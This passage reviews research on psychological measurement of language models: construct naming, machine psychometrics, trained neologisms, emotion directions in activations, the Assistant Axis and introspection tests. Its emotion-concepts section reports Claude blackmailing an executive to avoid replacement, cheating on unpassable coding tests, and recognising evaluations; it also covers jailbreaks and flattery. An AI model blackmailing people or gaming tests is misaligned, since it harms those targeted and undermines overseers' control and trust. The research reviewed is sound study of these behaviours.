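In 2024 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved false-belief tasks, like the one about Sally's marble, at the level of a six-year-old. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin contrasts this with a modified false-belief test, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. Someone who had heard only that GPT-4 has the theory of mind of a six-year-old would not expect this drop.

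Lin proposes a three-step rule for naming what a test measures in a model. By default, researchers should name the behaviour itself. They can call it an analogue of a human trait if they argue explicitly that the two are partly continuous. They should use the human word only if they have demonstrated measurement equivalence, which in practice means measurement invariance. For example, Lin labels a test of how consistently a model describes itself "self-referential response consistency", not "selfhood".

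Suppose some models agree strongly with statements such as "I worry about things". The default label for this is "agreement with statements about worry". To call it an "anxiety-analogous pattern", researchers would need a reason to think it works partly as anxiety does. Anxious people tend to overestimate dangers and avoid risks, so researchers could check whether the high-scoring models do the same when they give advice. The cautious label would then be similar to "episodic-like memory" in the research on jays. To call the pattern "anxiety" itself, researchers would have to show that the items relate to the trait in the same way in people and models.

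The last step seems too lenient, because a questionnaire could pass an invariance test just because people and models both tend to give answers that make them look good. The score would still not measure anxiety. The step also seems too strict, because one construct can need different measures in different things, as temperature does. Researchers who follow Lin's advice to rewrite the human items could test for equivalence only if people also answered the new versions.

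Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, welcome exchanges between cognitive science and AI research but call for careful and consistent language, and they warn about the moral implications of psychological terms. For example, a hospital that hears its assistant is "anxious" may start to worry about mistreating it, although the evidence is only a set of ratings. A neutral label such as "agreement with statements about worry" also carries a moral risk, because it would make suffering easy to overlook if a system did suffer.

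### Starting from what machines do

Researchers can also start from machine behaviour and look for constructs that describe it. In 2019, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues called in *Nature* for a science of "machine behaviour" that would study AI systems partly as biologists study animals. They adapted the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about a behaviour's mechanism, development, function and evolution. For example, if an assistant flatters its users, researchers could ask which inputs trigger the flattery, when it appeared in training, whether it keeps customers, and whether later models inherited it. These questions set a research agenda but didn't specify which attributes to measure.

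Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose eight dimensions, which together form a profile they call a "Machine Mindprint".

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Calibration | whether the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy |
| Source integrity | whether it separates supplied and retrieved evidence from inference and invention |
| Suggestibility resistance | whether it keeps to the facts under social pressure or misleading wording |
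| Context stability | whether it keeps to earlier facts and commitments, and describes its own abilities accurately |
| Expressive alignment | whether its emotional language suits the situation without manipulating the user |
| Tool integrity | whether it chooses suitable tools and reports their results faithfully |
| Drift monitoring | whether the other dimensions change after updates |
| Distributional grounding | whether its word statistics resemble those of well-founded text |

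Drift monitoring is a procedure for rechecking the others, and distributional grounding is a statistical signal that Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin suggest using in tests of source integrity, so neither is really a disposition. Context stability combines two things that may not occur together, since an assistant could remember every instruction and still claim to have read a file it cannot open.

Introducing new names also risks the jangle fallacy (the reverse of the jingle fallacy), where people treat one thing as two because it has two names. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn against "Artificial Mind Projection" and "Artificial Mind Blindness", which are close to what researchers on animal minds already call anthropomorphism and anthropodenial.

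A more useful idea in the paper is to divide hallucination, in which a model presents false or unsupported material as fact, into two possible failures. The model may be unable to tell which questions it can answer, or it may be too willing to answer when unsure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

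H is the share of answerable questions that the model answers, and F is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28.

Suppose Model A answers 90% of the answerable questions and 50% of the unanswerable ones, while Model B answers 50% and 10%. Both have a sensitivity of 1.28, so they are equally good at telling the two kinds of question apart. But A's criterion is −0.64 and B's is 0.64, so A answers too readily and B declines to answer too often. Comparing them by hallucination rate alone would make B look better informed.

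Lin describes a real case that fits this distinction. GPT-4 failed a test about social blunders when asked whether a character had known something, but succeeded when asked whether the character more likely knew or didn't know. It apparently had the relevant understanding but would not commit to an answer without near certainty.

For each dimension, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin want researchers to define the construct, write a set of tasks, and vary features such as the wording, the order of the evidence and the user's apparent authority. Researchers would then check reliability across paraphrases, random seeds, tool settings and dates. They would also check validity, for example by making sure that a test of sycophancy does not just measure politeness. They would test for invariance too, because a prompt that reveals uncertainty in one model may only trigger a refusal policy in another.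 Each report would include the model version, system prompt, tools, date, subject area and confidence intervals.

These are sensible requirements, but the proposal still has to meet them. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin say the immediate task is to build first protocols that others can test and criticise. "Suggestibility resistance", for instance, covers both holding firm against an insistent user and ignoring a misleading number in the question. If models that are good at one turn out to be bad at the other, using the new term for both will repeat the jingle fallacy.

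### A fingerprint in word ratings

Meyer and colleagues point to two first steps towards measures designed for language models. In one, Faulborn and colleagues collected open-ended responses to many paraphrased political statements and classified the stance of each response, while accounting for the effect of the wording. The other is Kriegmair and Wulff's study of more than 100,000 words. Both teams infer a disposition from behaviour across a large, controlled set of inputs and include response artifacts in their statistical models.

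Models are easy enough to tell apart. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that identified which model had written a text with 97% accuracy, even after paraphrasing. But Kriegmair and Wulff point out that it relied mostly on style, such as stock phrases and formatting. Style can identify a model without revealing anything about its opinions, just as handwriting can identify a person.

Kriegmair and Wulff's method instead isolates how a model judges particular words. Suppose the average rating across all models and words is 5 on a nine-point scale, and the average for "thunder" is 7. If Model A generally rates words 1 point above average, we would expect it to give "thunder" an 8. If it averages 9 over many repetitions, the extra point is specific to how Model A rates that word.

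A model's deviations on one quality, such as morality, were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 qualities than from other models' deviations. Its own deviations explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance, depending on the model. This supports the idea of a fingerprint, but the ratios don't show how strong the pattern is, because a ratio of 2 could mean 40% of the variance against 20%, or 2% against 1%.

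The models' ratings correlated only moderately with people's, at .48 to .67. Kriegmair and Wulff take this as a sign that models represent meaning partly in their own way, though a model that was mediocre at the task would also produce moderate correlations.

So far the fingerprint identifies a model but does not describe it. To build a construct from it, researchers would need to find out what the deviations have in common and what else they predict. For instance, they could check whether a model that rates words more harshly for morality also gives harsher advice about moral dilemmas.

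### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. In *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, they propose neologisms, new words for concepts the two do not yet share. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suspect that some general pattern behind the move still has no human name. In chess, researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn at least some of what machines have found.

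Human and machine concepts that look the same may differ too. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the machine's concept a separate name, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet studied. The separate name directly counters the jingle fallacy.

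Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that a useful new word must be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to almost everything and so conveys little. They want descriptions of AI to be more general than a map of every connection in a network and more informative than a list of its inputs and outputs. A learner must also be able to grasp the concept, and the word must combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

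Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider several objections. One is that models' concepts will move closer to ours as models improve. They answer that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap, because we do not yet know how to do what those systems do. Another objection is that existing words are enough if we write longer descriptions. They accept that this may be possible, but say that such descriptions would be too cumbersome for effective communication. This concession weakens the "can't" in their title. If a paragraph of ordinary English can describe any machine concept, new words make understanding easier but are not strictly necessary.

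### Training a word into a model

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. To add a word, researchers create a token with a new embedding and leave every other number in the model unchanged. They put the word into prompts and pair each prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training then adjusts only the new embedding:

choose E to minimise the average of L(prompt, preferred response, rejected response)

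E is the new word's embedding, and L is a penalty that falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. If nobody uses the word, the model behaves exactly as before.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this on Gemma, a Google model. To control response length, they replaced "ensure" with a new word in instructions such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". The model never met the length limits on the test questions with "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word.

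For diversity, they trained a new word to request an answer different from earlier ones, and tested it by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the right number within ten tries (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance even with 100 tries. With the new word, its guesses varied much more and it was much more likely to find the number.

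Length and variety are ordinary human ideas, so these two experiments show people conveying a concept to a machine. A third experiment was meant to convey a machine's concept to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a word for "good" by Gemma's own standard. When they asked for "extremely good" answers in this sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good", the model refused. Gemma often gives refusals its lowest scores, but the researchers could see that from the scores without a new word.

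### Asking what the new word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could explain its new words. They trained a small Gemma model on seven simple behaviours and asked it twelve open questions about each new word. Another model, Gemini, condensed the answers into an instruction. The researchers then replaced the new word with this instruction and checked whether the instruction had the same effect, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

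The table shows how far each method moved the model from its normal behaviour (0%) to the behaviour in the training examples (100%). Above 100%, the model overshoots the examples.

| Trained behaviour | New word | Model's description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
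| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked surprisingly well, given that the training data contained examples of each behaviour but no explanation of it. But a description can have a similar effect without being accurate. The one for wrong answers told the model, among other things, to respond with a random word or a string of characters. A judge would score that response as very wrong, but giving it is a different behaviour from giving a plausible false answer.

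The synonyms are even harder to trust. Training a new word has to start from the embedding of an existing one, which was "single" for four of the behaviours. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word that made it overuse "like", it listed "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These seem to reflect the starting word rather than what the new word had come to mean.

In an earlier, informal experiment, Gemma offered the most striking synonym, "lack", for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's responses shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. In a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems to people to be unrelated to the original but has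 the same effect on models.

Comparing "lack" with arbitrary words would show how unusual its effect is. Among the synonyms Gemma offered in the main experiment, "text" closed 60% of the gap and "record" closed none. Asking for "a text answer" is hardly evidence of a hidden machine concept, so some odd words may shorten responses for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. The blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out when models can describe what they have learned in this way.

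Most of the seven behaviours already have good English names, so a quality that people find hard to describe is a better test of the argument for new words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried one, training a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. Gemma achieved this for 67% of requests with the new word, compared with 28% when it saw five examples in the prompt instead. For short answers, the examples worked better, at 92% compared with 74% for the new word. The new word therefore helped more where ordinary language was least helpful, though this is a single concept in one small model.

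Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, independently tested the method on Mistral 7B, training 4,096 numbers for each new word. They trained one word for short answers and another for child-friendly answers, and compared them with plain English instructions. The new word closed 95.5% of the gap for short answers, compared with 94.8% for the instruction. The instruction did better for child-friendly answers, closing 85.7% of the gap compared with 69.2% for the new word.

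When Park and colleagues used both words together, the scores fell to 84.5% for shortness and 23.4% for child-friendliness. This is a weakness, because new words are supposed to combine as ordinary ones do. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues got better results by training several words jointly on examples that combined them, but people can use "short" and "simple" together without having practised the pair.

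### From a word to a measurement

A trained word that makes a model flatter users does not measure how much the model flatters them without it. The adjectives that Serapio-García and colleagues used to set a model's extraversion had the same limitation. A trained word also cannot provide a common scale for comparing different models, because its embedding is meaningful only relative to the numbers inside the model it was trained for.

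Researchers could still use a new word as the starting point for a measure. People could learn to recognise the behaviour from the examples that define the word, then rate how often it appears in ordinary responses from many models. Researchers would then have to check that raters agree, that the ratings are stable and that the ratings predict something else. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim do not claim to have done this. They accept that neologisms do not solve the problem of faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects the concepts a model uses, and they count a word as successful if it helps people communicate something useful.

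A new construct also starts without the network of evidence that gives an established one its meaning. "Suggestibility resistance" has little of the evidence that supported Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety test. If the construct is sound, models with high scores should keep correct answers when a confident user disagrees, but change their answers when the user offers good evidence. The scores should not merely reflect how polite or stubborn a model is, and they should fall after training that rewards agreement.

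Such predictions can fail even when researchers start from machine behaviour, as Contreras found with a questionnaire about what models do. Researchers can also test a construct without giving it a new name. For example, they can define "sycophancy", an old word for human behaviour, by what models do.

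## Measuring internal processes instead of answers

Behaviour is not the only evidence about an AI system. Researchers can also read the numbers inside it while it works, and change them.

Anyone with a model's weights can copy them exactly and start every trial from the same state. Developers can also keep old versions. Researchers at Anthropic used an earlier copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to study blackmail because the finished model recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. And researchers can train copies of one model in different ways and compare them, which psychologists cannot do with children. Outsiders can do most of this only with open-weight models.

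### A direction that stands for a concept

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A combination of these numbers, rather than a single one, can represent a concept such as desperation. To find that combination, researchers compare the average activations on texts that involve the concept with those on other texts.

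Suppose a model had only two numbers, called activations, per token. If they average (4, 1) on stories about desperate people and (2, 2) on all stories, the difference, (2, −1), is the direction for desperation. To score a new text, researchers multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results. A text with activations (5, 1) scores 5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 9, while one with (1, 3) scores −1.

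They can also steer the model by adding the direction to its activations:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

At a strength of 1, (1, 3) becomes (3, 2), and its score rises from −1 to 4. If the model then behaves more desperately, the direction influences its behaviour as well as accompanying the concept.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for 171 emotion words. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics without naming the emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed patterns also prominent in emotionally neutral dialogues.

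The directions responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user said Tylenol had taken away all their pain and asked for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the score for "terrified" in the model's later layers, although the user sounded just as happy.

In the main experiment, Claude played a company's email assistant and learned that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Claude blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. When the researchers added the "desperate" direction, at 5% of the typical size of the activations, the rate rose to 72%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to 0%.

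They also gave Claude programming tasks with tests that it could not pass honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly subtracted "desperate" and about 70% when they strongly added it. These figures compare two extremes, so the change from normal behaviour is smaller.

Other emotions had less predictable effects. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so a negative mood in general does not explain the result. Strong anger made Claude expose the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the affair for blackmail.

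In one of the programming tasks, the steered model cheated but showed no clear sign of desperation in its writing. Someone rating the transcript would have missed the cause, and a questionnaire might not have revealed it either.

### Emotions or concepts of emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on people's emotions and driven by these internal representations. They do not claim that it feels anything. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think even this goes too far. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while. They argue that Claude has learned the concept of fear without having a state that has these effects. They want evidence of sustained changes in a model's attention, processing speed and kinds of response, but do not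 require it to have a body.

Anthropic's own results support part of this objection. The directions mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current passage, and the same directions represented the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters. Researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state and found no convincing evidence of one. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that a language model can draw on earlier text at any point, so it may not have to keep an emotion continuously active.

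Another part of the objection is weaker. Goldenberg and Gross point out that brain activity varies greatly from one instance of fear to the next, whereas Claude seems to have one consistent pattern per emotion. But averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single direction however much the stories differ, so the method cannot show that the pattern is uniform. They also argue that a model cannot reorganise its processing because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. But that structure still lets the weight a model gives to earlier words vary with the text. An experiment could test whether desperation changes those weights.

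In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the first part of the study on Gemma 2 27B, using new stories written by Claude. In both models, the main dimension ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. Its correlation with people's ratings was .72 in Gemma and .81 in Claude. A second dimension, from calm to intense emotions, appeared only with all 171 words and in later layers, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

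This version of Gemma was a base model, so the pattern does not depend on training as an assistant. Some of it does not depend on context either, since the correlation for pleasantness was already .48 in Gemma's token embeddings, before the first layer. The neat arrangement of emotions therefore partly reflects what the words mean, as Goldenberg and Gross would expect. This does not account for the steering results, which Hollowell did not try to reproduce.

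A direction may also track something that tends to occur with the concept rather than the concept itself. Hollowell searched 47,274 documents for the token on which each direction scored highest. For 90 of the 171 emotions, that token was a numeral, a symbol, a space or a function word. Among the top-scoring documents, 148 contained the emotion's name, but the score peaked on the name in only nine of them. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top-scoring documents for both "desperate" and "surprised".

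Random directions picked out such uninformative tokens even more often. Most of the emotion directions did find emotional passages, and they are better at identifying passages than single words. A company that used the "desperate" direction to trigger an alarm would still need to know how often engine patents set it off.

### How far a model is from its usual character

The same method can measure which character a model is playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, such as editor, ghost and consultant. Each model gave up to 1,200 answers per role, and another language model discarded those that were out of character. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and found the main dimension along which the roles differed. Bards and ghosts were at one end, and reviewers and consultants were at the other, close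 to the default assistant. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations of the default assistant minus the average over the roles.

Even when told to act as an economist, Qwen 3 32B answered that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant persona, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering models towards the assistant persona made them more resistant to jailbreaks, in this case prompts that assign a harmful character to get round safety training.

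The researchers also tried a gentler method, which changes the activations only when the score falls below a chosen minimum. For a direction of length 1, the rule is

new activations = old activations + direction × max(minimum − score, 0)

If the minimum is 5, a score of 3 rises to 5 and a score of 6 stays the same. Setting a minimum cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with little change on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues used these same tests to choose the best of many settings, so the benefit may be smaller on new tests.

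The axis can also be used to track how a model's character changes during a conversation. The models stayed close to the assistant character while helping with code, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about their own nature. A questionnaire given at the start may therefore describe a different character from the one a distressed user meets later.

In another experiment, the models played a role for one turn and then received a harmful request. Models whose first-turn score on the axis was farther from the assistant, their usual character, tended to comply more often on the second turn (correlations of .39 to .52). But this distance is only a rough guide to danger, because an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant and the demon gives more harmful answers.

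A useful dimension found in one model may not exist in another. The roles' positions on the main dimension correlated above .92 between every pair of models. On the second dimension, the correlation was .89 between Qwen and Llama but below .61 between Gemma and either of them. Gemma's third dimension had almost nothing in common with Qwen's or Llama's.

### When a self-report counts as introspection

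Access to activations also allows a better test of models' self-reports, because researchers can change an internal state and see whether the report changes with it. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report.

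Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini could not do. It probably came from other writers' accounts of their work, so it does not count as introspection. They also asked Gemini whether its temperature (the randomness setting) was high or low. When the setting was low, Gemini correctly answered that it was low, on the grounds that its earlier answers had been consistent and focused. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting had influenced the text on which Gemini based its answer.

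Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, would not accept this inference as introspection. Lindsey requires a model's state to influence its self-report from inside the model, whereas anyone reading Gemini's answers could have made the same inference. Similarly, a man who hears himself slurring and concludes that he is drunk is right, but a bystander could have told him. Lindsey also requires the model to represent that it is in a certain state, not just put the state into words. A model pushed towards the word "love" might say "I am thinking about love" without representing that it is doing so.

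The stricter definition matters if researchers want to learn something from self-reports that they wouldn't learn from the model's other output. Users who only want an accurate answer have less reason to care how the model got it.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. In some trials, Lindsey added the direction for a word such as "dust" or "poetry" to the activations, and in others added nothing. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly.

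Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%, still far below 20%. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

The model still failed most trials. In one trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections often took over the model's answer or made it incoherent.

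In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. At each model's best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Neither reported an injection when there was none, though Qwen had only 30 such trials.

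The wrong guesses are more informative than the successes, as they were with Clever Hans. A model that could partly identify the injected concept should make near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Qwen seems to have detected something unusual without identifying it, then defaulted to a common, concrete word. Even a correct name is weak evidence of introspection, because adding the direction for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" whether or not it can introspect.

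The detections also need controls for a general tendency to say yes. At some settings, an injected Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It reported its own injections more often than that, so the tendency to say yes explains only part of the result. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also builds its measure around sham trials and false alarms.

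### What the models notice

An unusual prompt might lead a model to report an injected thought even when nothing was injected. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by telling models in the prompt that they were obsessed with a concept, without changing their activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish these trials from those with a real injection.

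These models may therefore detect only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues accept that this does not rule out introspection, since a system could notice a state without knowing where it came from, just as people with a tune in their head often can't say where they heard it. But a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activations grew too large would also detect injections, and nobody would call that self-awareness. Researchers studying whether animals know when they are uncertain faced the same difficulty, and they needed evidence from the brain as well as behaviour to make progress.

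Evidence about internal processes is easier to get with open-weight models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a model's detection of disturbances to two groups of internal features. The first group responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the second group, which normally makes the model answer no. Naming the concept relies mostly on separate mechanisms in later layers, which is consistent with the model's many wrong guesses about the concept.

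The researchers also identified which kind of training produces the ability. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one, so it was not detecting injections. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers then trained copies of an earlier version of OLMo on normal, shuffled or reversed pairs. With normal pairs, correct detections exceeded false alarms by 14.4 percentage points. With shuffled pairs the difference was 0.6 points, and with reversed pairs false alarms exceeded correct detections by 21.8 points.

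Post-training may both create this ability and hide it. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts. A low detection rate can therefore reflect a learned tendency not to report injections, just as a model can answer grammar questions wrongly even when its probabilities show knowledge of the grammar.

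### Old concepts with better evidence

These methods still depend on human choices. Sofroniew and colleagues started from 171 English words, so a state that none of them describes would have no direction of its own. Lu and colleagues derived the main dimension from the data, but a different list of roles might have produced a different one. Researchers also interpret a direction by looking at what scores high and low on it, as they do with the factors behind a questionnaire.

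So far, the methods mostly provide better evidence about familiar concepts such as emotion, introspection and playing a part, though the experiments suggest dividing some of these differently. An emotion can influence one passage without being anyone's lasting state, and a model can detect a disturbance without identifying its content. The Assistant Axis is closer to a new construct, because people have no trained default character to measure their distance from. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the main dimension ran from "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" to "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter", which spans several of the Big Five traits.

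Models are harder to compare by internal measures than by their answers. Like a newly trained word, a direction has meaning only inside its own model, so Lu and colleagues could compare how the models arranged the roles, but not the models' raw scores. For now, these methods are better for tracking one model through a conversation or its training than for deciding which of two models is more cautious.
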